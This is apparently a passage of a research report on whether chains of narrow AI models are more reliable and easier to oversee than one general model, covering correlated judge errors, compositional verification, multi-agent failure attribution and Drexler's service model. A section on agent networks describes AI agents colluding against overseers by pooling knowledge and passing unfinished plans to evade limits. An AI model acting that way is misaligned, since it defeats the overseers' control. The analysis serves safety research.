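Differences in regulation make it hard to compare fields. Waymo has to report even minor contact with another vehicle, and California can suspend the company's permits, whereas the public learned about the pattern of errors in COMPAS from journalists. A long list of faults may therefore reflect good reporting, and having fewer recalls does not mean that risk scores are safer than driverless cars.

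### The same work done by a general-purpose model

None of these records includes a general-purpose model doing the same job under the same rules, so they can't show whether narrow systems fail less often. A fair test in medicine would give Epic's model and a language model the same patient records, have both produce a risk score every 15 minutes, and compare the scores with the same later diagnoses. The hospital could then calculate an AUC for each model. Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO already counted a general-purpose model's errors in a similar way, but on published cases rather than on patients in a hospital.

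The same would be true in court if a language model produced a risk score for each defendant. There is no obvious general-purpose counterpart to specialised driving systems that has driven a comparable distance.

However, most people would also ask a language model to write summaries, and errors in those are much harder to count. Relins and Birks conclude that each new use needs its own evidence, and they recommend that police forces pause operational use until suitable tests exist. They also cite a 2025 study by Rein in which general-purpose models wrote code that passed automatic tests but was often unfit for use. Waymo's crash figures have a similar gap, since they leave out errors that don't cause a crash, such as driving into a closed lane.

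Suppliers may also change narrow systems after people have measured them, a concern Relins and Birks raise about general-purpose models. Epic replaced a weighted sum with a collection of decision trees, and Waymo updates its software continually. People could measure each new version the same way as the old one because the task and the output had stayed the same. A police force that used a language model to write summaries would have to work out again how to judge them after such a change.

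## What checking each part says about a chain of models

How often a chain of models succeeds depends not only on each model's success rate but also on whether the models fail in the same cases, what they pass to each other, and whether later steps can correct earlier mistakes. Engineers can sometimes combine proofs about the parts into a proof about the whole, but only if they can state exactly what each part must pass to the next. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument for modules therefore holds for only some chains of narrow models.

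### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a pipeline has twenty steps and a single failure ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the pipeline succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the pipeline succeeds only 36% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a chain can have and still succeed with probability *s* is:

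- steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

If each step in a chain succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of about 69 steps has an even chance of success. Raising the rate to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. This favours specialists, because models that are each only slightly better at their one step can make a much longer chain workable. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes the same pattern as a baseline for AI agents, with the length of the task in place of the number of steps.

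Unless the steps fail independently, the same step success rates can produce very different pipeline success rates. If twenty steps at 95% all fail in the same 5% of cases, the pipeline succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same case, the failures add up to 100% and the pipeline never succeeds. An auditor who knows only each step's exact success rate can therefore conclude only that the pipeline succeeds between 0% and 95% of the time. For twenty steps at 99%, the range is 80% to 99%.

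Real agents also break the other assumptions, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful starting model but not a confirmed law. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success on long tasks often falls faster than the formula predicts.

### Adding a checker

Checking each step can help a great deal. Suppose a second model reviews every step, catches 90% of the errors and never raises a false alarm, and the system corrects each error caught. A step's accuracy then rises from 95% to 99.5%, and the twenty steps succeed 90% of the time instead of 36%.

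The benefit is much smaller if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this tendency in language models that judge which of two answers is better. Three frontier judges from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 5% of cases at 7.7 times that rate. The second judge would then catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, instead of 92%.

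| Each step succeeds | Twenty steps, no checker | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches 40% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% | 98% | 89% |
| 95% | 36% | 90% | 54% |

More checkers don't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with this formula, where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

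- effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, so the group was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.

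A specialised checker might do better if it was trained separately on different data, but none of these studies tested one. The nearest evidence is that the frontier judges shared few errors with smaller open models. Adding five of these models to a group of six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. Three of the frontier judges reached 93.3% by themselves. Specialists fine-tuned from the same general-purpose model may be poor checks on each other, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same base architecture.

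Bloomfield and Rushby warn against the same multiplication in safety engineering. If a system and its backup each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in 100 million uses. They call this simplistic, because a situation that is hard for one system may also be hard for the other, and nobody could run enough tests to confirm that the failures are independent. They still recommend diverse layers of protection, which can reduce how often a simple, well-understood safeguard is needed.

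### What passes between the parts

Testing ten models one at a time doesn't test any of the interfaces between them, where one model's output becomes another's input. A straight chain of ten models has only nine interfaces, but if the models can call each other freely, any of the 45 possible pairs may matter.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among parts that each meet their requirements. They describe a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and its software switched priority among them. Its classification of the woman kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never determined where she was heading. Some of the classifications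 were wrong, but the sensors would have passed a test of whether they could detect her.

### Proving a pair from its parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to build a proof about a system from proofs about its parts. In its simplest form, it has two premises and a conclusion:

- part A works correctly whenever its input meets condition P;
- part B always delivers an output that meets condition P;
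- therefore A works correctly whenever B supplies its input.

For example, a warehouse cart might need 3 metres to stop. Part B is a camera network that estimates the distance to the wall ahead, and part A is a controller that brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 4 metres. Condition P is that the estimate is never more than half a metre too long. If P holds, the wall is at least 3.5 metres away when the controller brakes, so the cart stops with at least half a metre to spare (ignoring the short delay between estimates). Engineers can prove this without examining the network. If they can also prove that the network always meets P, the cart will never hit the wall.

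They could later replace the network with any other that meets P, and the proof about the controller would still hold. P is also a weaker requirement than accuracy. An estimate that is 2 metres too short still meets P, because it only makes the cart stop early.

### Where the method breaks

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding usable conditions as the main challenge for this method. When models pass free text to each other, there may be no usable condition. If one model summarises a patient's record and another uses the summary to choose a drug, the summary has to mention everything that matters to the choice. A program can check that the summary includes every entry on the record's allergy list, but not that it includes a bad reaction a nurse described in a note. If engineers replaced the summary with a form that has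 fixed fields, a program could check that every field has a valid value, though not that the value is true. This is a good reason to prefer narrow outputs inside a chain, whatever the size of the models that produce them.

Feedback loops can make the reasoning circular. Suppose A and B each repeat whatever number the other sends, so each outputs a number below 10 as long as its input is below 10. If the first number is 50, they pass 50 back and forth forever without either breaking its guarantee. The engineers also have to prove that the first number is below 10 and that each exchange keeps it there.

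An earlier part can also give a later part inputs unlike those it was tested on, even if the earlier part makes no mistakes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on notes written by doctors but 70% of the time on notes that another model has shortened. If a tenth of its inputs are shortened notes, its success rate falls to about 96%. A chain of twenty independent steps with that success rate would succeed about 45% of the time, compared with 82% if each step were right 99% of the time.

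### A plane that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses each camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the line and which way the plane is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer, and the steering changes the next image, so an error can take the plane to a position where the network is less reliable.

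In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) left the network out and allowed its estimates to be completely wrong. They then computed the least demanding condition on the estimates that would keep the plane within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead. In the simplest version, the network can give nine estimates. When the plane is far to the right and pointing right, three of these are safe because they all make the controller turn left. Two of those three are wrong, so an accuracy test would count them as errors even though they do no harm.

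This completes the controller's half of the proof. The other half would have to show that the camera and network always meet the condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely. They propose a monitor that checks the network's estimates against the condition while the plane is moving. For both versions of the network they analysed, the chance of a violation approached certainty as the plane taxied for longer. The system would therefore need a safe response, such as stopping the plane, for when the monitor detects a violation.

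Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculated the probability that the plane strays too far from the line instead of trying to prove that the network always works. They measured how often TaxiNet gives each estimate for each position of the plane, using separate sets of pictures for bright and dark conditions. The network got the plane's heading right 91.25% of the time in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They combined these measurements with models of the controller and the plane's movement over 40 time steps. The table gives the worst-case probability, assuming at least a 90% chance that the plane starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

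| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Worst-case chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |

In bright light, multiplying success rates would have greatly underestimated the system's reliability. By that calculation, a network that is right 91.25% of the time has less than a 3% chance of being right 40 times in a row, yet the plane stays close enough to the line at least 97% of the time. Many wrong estimates are harmless, and the controller can correct the effects of others at later steps. A feedback loop can therefore make a system much more reliable than its parts, although it also makes a proof harder.

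The state one stage leaves the system in can matter more than how hard the next stage is. Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated race car. Its worst-case chance of failure was 34% over four consecutive left turns, but 51% over a right turn, two straights and a single left turn. Straights by themselves caused no failures, so they probably left the car in positions from which it handled the left turn badly.

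Watson and colleagues deal with this by attaching conditions to each stage. If the starting positions meet the stage's first condition, its chance of failure is at most ε, and the positions at the end meet its second condition. Engineers can join two stages only if the end condition of one guarantees the starting condition of the next. The combined chance of failure is then at most:

- 1 − (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂)

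For twenty stages with a 1% failure rate each, the chain's failure rate is at most 18%. This matches the 82% success rate for twenty independent steps, but it relies on a proof about each handover instead of assuming independence.

The result still depends on the pictures being typical of what the plane will encounter. The calculation also treats each estimate as a new random draw whose probabilities depend only on the plane's position, but glare that causes an error in one picture may well cause one in the next.

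### Whether narrow parts add up to a general agent

If developers connect enough narrow models, the result may have the broad abilities that make general-purpose models hard to oversee. Drexler agrees that it could have them but argues that it could still be safer. In his proposal, comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task, and other services assign tasks or develop new services. He compares this to companies, which divide work among specialists to do things no individual could.

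In Drexler's view, such a system doesn't have to behave like a single agent with goals of its own, because each task in it, including the development of new services, has a limited scope and duration. Developers can also train services in ways that discourage planning unrelated to the task. He adds that a system can be transparent as a whole even if its components are opaque.

Critics doubted that such systems would stay in use. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI "tools", which only advise people, would lose out to agents that act, because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and a system that can choose its own data and experiments can learn better. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Drexler in 2019 that unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services because their internal structure would be more efficient. He added that the world could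 not rely on global coordination to stop people from building them.

Both arguments are mainly about competition, so they could be right even if bounded services are easier to oversee. Gwern's argument also suggests how a system could gradually lose that advantage. An operator in a hurry might stop requiring human approval at one step or let a service take more kinds of action, and the earlier tests and proofs might then no longer apply. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves, since quality matters more than speed in those choices. That is plausible for a company's yearly plan but less so for the thousands of small decisions inside a pipeline.

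Drexler also wrote that generality was "a challenge, not a default" for AI systems. This forecast has held up poorly, because a single language model can now do many of the tasks he expected separate services to do. But developers who want separate services can still build them.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite Drexler's model as a precedent but see it as a source of risk. They argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent coordinates the work on a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. No single agent can do financial analysis, so tests of each agent alone would not reveal that the group can.

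Tomašev and colleagues warn that a network of agents could suddenly become much more capable, for example when someone adds a better coordinator, and that people might not notice at first. They therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which an operator can make the whole system coordinate just by improving how the agents communicate. More generally, models judged safe individually can still enable harm when combined.

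The agents might also work together against their overseers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns of such collusion and suggests limiting what an agent knows, what it does and how far ahead it can plan. A group might get around each limit by pooling its members' knowledge, combining their actions and passing an unfinished plan from one agent to the next.

Drexler concedes that linked services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says that avoiding this needs further study. He is more confident about deliberate deception, which he thinks developers can readily prevent. Collusion becomes harder as systems grow more numerous and more diverse in their knowledge, histories and roles, and a single critic that refuses to take part can expose it. He recommends using many different systems, having some criticise the others, and keeping no memory between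 problems.

Developers have to create these conditions deliberately, and ordinary commercial practice may work against them. Agents are more useful when they remember earlier work. Companies may also find it simplest to run many copies of one model, and Tomašev and colleagues expect copies to coordinate more easily. Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems to. The frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study shared many errors, which is not collusion but does suggest that models from different companies are less diverse than Drexler's argument requires.

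## Experiments with chains of models

Experiments so far don't show that a chain of models is easier to supervise than a single model. When a chain fails, automated tools can identify the component responsible more than half the time, but they usually miss the exact step where the error occurred. Splitting a task among several models improves results on some tasks and makes them much worse on others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose models given narrow roles, so chains of specialised models may behave differently.

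### The case for small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argues that developers should build AI agents mainly from small models. It counts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small. An agent uses only a little of what a large model can do, because long prompts confine the model to jobs such as choosing a tool or filling in a form. A small model fine-tuned for one such job could replace the large one. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

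The paper also explains how to switch an agent to small models. Developers record every request the agent sends to its large model, remove personal data, and sort the requests into recurring tasks. They then fine-tune a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and keep the large model for conversation and difficult cases. The paper estimates that small models could handle 60% of the requests in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates office workflows), and 70% in Cradle (which operates a computer by looking at the screen). These estimates come from reviewing what each agent uses its model for, and the paper doesn't report replacing any of the models and measuring the result.

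The paper's evidence concerns cost and capability. It says that systems built from small specialists are "faster to debug", but does not test this. Its most relevant argument for supervision is that a small model trained on a single output format should make fewer formatting errors, which matters when a program that reads the output needs it in an exact form.

Format errors cause many failures. *MASLab* (2025) ran a multi-agent system called AgentVerse on a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. Format errors accounted for about a fifth of the failures on one test and more than half on two others. But these errors are the easiest to catch, since a few lines of code can reject a badly formatted answer.

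Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, also want small models to be the default and add more safeguards. A program checks the form of every output, a second small model tries to repair faulty ones, and a large model takes over if the repair fails or the small model is too uncertain. A person or another model has to approve sensitive actions, such as payments, before they are taken. They concede that large models are still better at safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar conditions. An overseer would probably worry most about those cases, so the hardest part of oversight would still involve a large general-purpose model.

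### How groups of models fail

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied records of multi-agent systems that had failed at their tasks, and sorted the causes into 14 types. Three people independently labelled 15 of the records to test whether the types were clear. Their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then took over the labelling, and matched expert labels 94% of the time. The types fall into three groups:

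- faults in the system's design, such as badly specified tasks or roles;
- breakdowns between agents, as when one ignores or withholds information;
- inadequate checking of the results.

Later studies have applied these labels to other systems, and the mix of labels varies a good deal. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) examined teams of small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). A language model labelled 88% of their conversations as having design faults. Training the models to make better use of each other's information reduced some other failures but left this figure almost unchanged. A conversation can have several labels, so design faults don't necessarily explain 88% of the wrong answers. Still, the result suggests that improving the models does not fix a badly designed team.

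Adding a stronger model doesn't always help either. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), agents could consult more capable models while they worked. In software-repair runs where the agents did not choose when to consult, many of the failures involved an agent ignoring the advice it received. This was much less common on a second benchmark.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in a pipeline of several models that produced a forecast. The earlier stages found little real evidence, but the later stages did not check this and gave a confident probability anyway. Testing the last stage alone, with only good evidence, would miss this problem. In another case from the paper, agents that criticised each other's forecasts talked a minority out of a correct view. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025)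 recommends looking both for failures that interaction makes more common and for failures that can occur only in a group.

### Five arrangements compared

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the arrangement of agents affects how well they perform. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task: financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line work and planning in the game Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and roughly the same computing budget.

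In the "independent" arrangement, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the "debate" arrangement, the agents discuss the task until they agree. In the third, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and checks what they return. The hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange messages.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
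| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work their coordination failures cause, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents get 17 times as many tasks wrong. Kim and colleagues also compared the rates of failed tasks, and put the ratio between teams and single agents at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply even smaller ratios, from 0.98 for debate to 1.18 for independent agents. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification did not significantly predict success. The figure of 17.2 is also weak evidence about errors that travel down a chain, because independent agents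 never see each other's work.

The types of error provide better evidence for the orchestrator. Agents sometimes failed to use information they had already established, at a baseline rate of 16% to 25%. This rate fell to 8% with an orchestrator but stayed at 24% with independent agents. Contradictions also became less common. However, coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator to 12.4% in the hybrid. Having a single agent check the others' work therefore seems to help, while additional channels between the agents create new ways to fail.

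The type of task mattered far more than how the agents were arranged. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised average success from 35% to 63%. One agent could read the news, another study company filings and a third assess a company's operations without waiting for each other. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the previous one, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams only 17% to 35%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all of them could already see.

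This finding counts against pipelines, because their steps depend on each other. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably exceed that level on many more tasks. Developers may still choose a chain because it is cheaper or easier to control, but these results give them little reason to expect it to be more accurate.

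### A checker with the same blind spots

An orchestrator can correct only the errors it recognises. Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from different companies share many errors. In one dataset from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

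The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models had different developers and designs. A strong checker should still catch more errors overall than a weak one. But when the strong checker makes a mistake, the model it is checking is more likely to have made the same one, particularly if that model is also strong.

The study also used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. Each judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It scored stronger models too low, because it could not recognise correct answers that it would have missed. In a pipeline, a checker like this would approve some errors and change some right answers to wrong ones. These false alarms make checking less useful than it appears in a calculation that assumes there are none.

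In the study's simulated job market, each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). With language models, the figure was about 20%. Some of this increase is reasonable, since most firms should reject a poor applicant. But it also means that an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the firms chose independently.

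The Nvidia researchers' method could make this worse. If a developer trains both a worker and its checker on records from the same large model, both may inherit that model's mistakes. Comparing their errors with those of two specialists trained on separate data would be an easy test, but none of these studies did it.

### Finding the step that failed

To repair a chain, an operator needs to know which part failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could work this out. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each. If a run contained several mistakes, the experts looked for the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

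The labelling took three experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models that read the logs named the right agent 53.5% of the time at best, and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

These logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, therefore recorded 220 failures with complete inputs, settings and tool results. They also let the investigating model rerun the system from a suspected step to see what would change.

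*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate method to the failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected. The method starts from the wrong final answer and traces which earlier steps supplied the information behind it. A language model marks where an error entered, whether a later step corrected it, and whether the agents got stuck repeating themselves. This leaves at most four candidate steps. The model then judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have made the run succeed.

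| Investigation | Right component | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built system | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 67% | 50% |

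This is progress within about 18 months, although the rows are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues told the investigating model the correct answer to each task. When they withheld the answers, their results from full logs fell to 59% for components and 26% for steps. Some failures are also easier to trace than others. Random guessing finds the right step 19% of the time on the generated systems but only 4% on the hand-built system.

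A tool's accuracy on one collection of failures is a poor guide to how well it would work on another system. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average step accuracy of 57.6% across five sets of failures, some of which researchers had planted, but simply giving a language model the whole log scored 52% on the same sets. According to Liao and colleagues, that simple method scores 5% and 16% on the two sets in the table.

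Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the cause. Suppose a research agent invents a sales figure and a checking agent approves it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is responsible because the run could still have recovered until it approved the figure. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would lead an operator to replace different parts. Even with a shared definition, Chen and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately well at first, scoring 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

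Early mistakes are particularly hard to find. In Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and several specialist roles, the investigating model located 52% of the failures that arose in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of this system's failures began early, when the orchestrator planned the work. Across the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, planners and orchestrators caused 18% to 29% of failures. The Nvidia researchers expect developers to keep a large model for jobs such as planning, at least at first. A pipeline of specialists could therefore still depend on one broad model whose mistakes are the hardest to trace.

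An operator also has to notice that a run has failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error message. When several language models judged the same failed runs, they sometimes disagreed about the cause, even though they all had the correct answer.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) presents a lightweight, specialised tool that finds faulty steps without generating any text. On the failures from Zhang and colleagues, it did this better than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. This promising result fits the suggestion from the oversight games that specialisation may be more useful in the overseer than in the system it oversees.

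### What separate parts offer an overseer

There is still a good case for pipelines, and experiments support part of it. An operator can record exactly what one component passes to another at every hand-off, whereas a single model that produces an answer in one go leaves no such record. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs from their logs, the share of steps that the investigating model located fell from 30% to 19%. The inputs let an investigator distinguish a component that reasoned badly from one that received bad information.

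A single agent that works in many steps does leave a log, however. One of the three systems in the study was SWE-Agent, a single agent for software repair. Chen and colleagues treated its planning and tool use as separate components. With full logs, the investigating model identified the right component in 64% of SWE-Agent's failures and the right step in 30%. The corresponding figures for the two multi-agent systems were about 67% and 31%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that complete logs matter more than the number of agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that even a complete log doesn't establish why a run failed, because several explanations may fit it.

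A stronger reason to separate the parts is probably that each can then have restricted permissions, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend for modules in general. For example, the component of a pipeline that reads web pages needs no access to the bank account, so a malicious page can't make it pay anyone directly. These experiments counted failed tasks, not the damage a failure could cause, so they don't test this argument.

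Operators can also replace a faulty part without rebuilding the rest, but they can't assume that a better part makes a better system. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, a team of strong Anthropic models scored 42% with a weaker orchestrator and 32% with a strong one. Each arrangement was tested on at most 100 questions, so the gap could be due to chance, and using a weaker orchestrator with strong models did not help when the models came from OpenAI or Google. The result is still a good reason to retest the whole pipeline after changing one component, and that retesting takes up some of the effort that replaceable parts are supposed to save.

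### A comparison that is still missing

None of these studies gives the same task to one large model and to a chain of small specialists, then compares how often each fails and how many of the failures an overseer catches. Kim and colleagues mostly compared a single agent with a team made from the same model. Their closest evidence comes from web research, where teams that combined strong and weak models under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the strong model. For all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers.

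This counts somewhat against a chain in which a large model directs many small ones. But the weak models in these teams were general-purpose, and nobody had fine-tuned them for their roles. Fine-tuning is the Nvidia researchers' main proposal. Kim and colleagues list teams of specialised models as a subject for future work.

The studies of failure have the same limitation. The automatically generated systems that Zhang and colleagues examined all ran on GPT-4o, so a "data analyst" and a "web researcher" were the same model with different prompts. MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors are also one model with different prompts. Models trained for a single task might do better, because they would make fewer format errors and have fewer unrelated skills to misuse. They might also do worse. A general-purpose model has at least some chance of noticing that a summary is nonsensical, while a model trained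 only to extract dates from summaries would probably extract them without noticing the problem.

A fair experiment would need at least three systems: a large model working alone, a chain of prompts to the same model, and a chain of small fine-tuned models with the same division of work. Researchers could plant the same faults in each, keep equally complete logs, and measure how many faults a person or monitor finds and how long it takes. Comparing the first two systems would show how dividing the work affects oversight, and comparing the last two would show the effect of replacing the general model with small specialists.
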